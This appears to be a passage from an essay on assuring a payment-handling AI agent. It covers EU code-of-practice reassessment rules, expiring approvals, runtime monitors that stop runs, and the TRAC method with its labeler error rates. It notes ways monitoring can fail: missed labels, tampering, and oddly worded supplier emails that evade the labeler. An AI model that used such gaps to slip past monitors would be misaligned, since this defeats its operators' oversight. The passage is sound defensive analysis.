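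Regulators have begun to require renewed assessments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, the model or its use changes materially, there is a serious incident or near miss, or new developments undermine the evaluations. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish a full reassessment before releasing the new version.

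For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months. The company may skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer when compared with a reference model for every identified risk. Between full assessments, the company must run lighter tests at points it defines in advance, for example by time or by the amount of computing power used in training. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must also assess risks under their overall safety framework at least every 12 months.

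These rules are weaker than an approval that expires. An unchanged model can go without the six-month update indefinitely unless something else triggers one. The rules also set periods in months, but the evidence a developer needs depends on the number of runs. In six months, the firm's agent does 500 runs, while a popular model may do billions. The code also addresses large-scale risks from a few developers. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. The firm isn't one of them, but it can borrow the idea of listing the conditions that would end an approval.

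The firm's approval of the agent could expire after 1,000 runs or one year, whichever comes first, or sooner if the model, the tools or the mix of invoices changes. With 600,000 clean test runs, the firm could claim that the chance of an unapproved payment before the approval expires is at most 0.5%, at 95% confidence. For deployment C, it could claim a total risk of at most 1%, but only if it follows the full test schedule. When the firm can no longer afford a renewal, it has to shut the agent down.

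### Monitors that can stop a run

The measures so far limit how long the firm relies on its tests. A *runtime monitor* instead checks each run as it happens and blocks a violation before it takes effect. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the run.

Such a monitor observes only one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as confidentiality. It can't check future steps, so it must stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if a later step could have put things right. It must also detect every violation after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that any rule a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property. Stopping a run early never violates such a rule, but it can leave a task unfinished. In one of his examples, a monitor prevents a seller who has been paid from doing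 anything except provide the service, but it can't force the seller to act.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced by stopping the run. A monitor can enforce "every request gets an answer within 50 steps" by stopping the run before the limit, but it can't enforce "within 50 seconds", because time continues after the run stops. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalised this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every action that could break the rule is one it can prevent. For example, it can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can block the login.

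The payment rule meets this condition if the monitor sees each payment request before the bank does. If the monitor reads only the bank's statement the next morning, it can report an unapproved payment but can't prevent it. Schneider also requires that the monitor see every relevant action and that the system be unable to tamper with the monitor.

A monitor may be stricter than the rule. For instance, the firm could allow payments only to 40 listed suppliers, which would prevent some harmful payments but also delay legitimate ones. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper in such cases needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every harmless case correctly.

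### Monitoring rules about language

The payment gate works with yes-or-no values. To check a rule like "never promise a supplier a payment date without a manager's consent", the monitor must first determine whether an email contains a promise. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits the monitoring between two programs. A *labeler*, which can be a language model, determines which basic statements are true at each step. A second program then applies the LTL formula to these labels by formula progression. The paper calls this method TRAC and proves that its "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always correct if the labeler makes no mistakes.

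Tests in three simulated environments compared TRAC with language models that judged agents' whole logs directly. In one environment, the agents planned truck deliveries of 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In the others, they cooked a meal in a text game or used a thermometer in a science experiment. Over 40 runs, TRAC with a small labeler found violations more accurately than the largest models did on their own. Giving the models the correct labels didn't reliably help, so a good part of their difficulty was in reasoning about the order of events.

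The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because Alamdari and colleagues used TRAC with perfect labels to decide which answers were correct. But a separate experiment with artificial logs also showed that models have trouble with temporal rules. The models had to determine whether one event eventually followed another, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at gaps of about ten steps and did little better than guessing as the gaps grew. The strongest models handled this rule well but were less accurate with a more complicated one. The models had no tools, but a model that can write a short program to check the log could avoid much of this problem.

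TRAC's weakness is the labeler. The labels were 77% to 79% accurate in the truck environment and 87% to 99% accurate in the other two. Even if a labeler is right at 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all 1,000 steps of a run correctly is only about 1 in 23,000, so the guarantee would almost never apply to a whole run. False alarms are also a problem, because a monitor that wrongly stops the agent at 1% of steps would end an average run after about 100 steps. Alamdari and colleagues have a version of TRAC that restarts its checks after each verdict so that the firm can count violations. This resets only the monitor, and the agent keeps its files and memories.

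Another version tries to prevent violations. It samples possible continuations to estimate the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the chance is too high, it picks the best of five new outputs, reminds the model of the rule, or switches to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every model in every environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. Alamdari and colleagues deliberately avoided models so capable that they rarely violated the rules, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

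With monitoring, the firm can therefore claim that no unapproved payment will occur in deployment A, B or C, provided that the gate sees and controls every payment, the agent can't alter the gate, and only managers can create approvals. For the rule about promises, it can claim only a lower risk. Suppose clean tests without the monitor put an upper limit of 0.1% on the chance of an improper promise per run, and the monitor misses one such promise in 100. The chance that one gets through in 1,000 runs is then at most about 1%. This assumes that the monitor catches improper promises in use as reliably as it did when the firm measured it. An unusually worded email from a supplier could lead the agent to make a promise in words that the labeler doesn't recognise.
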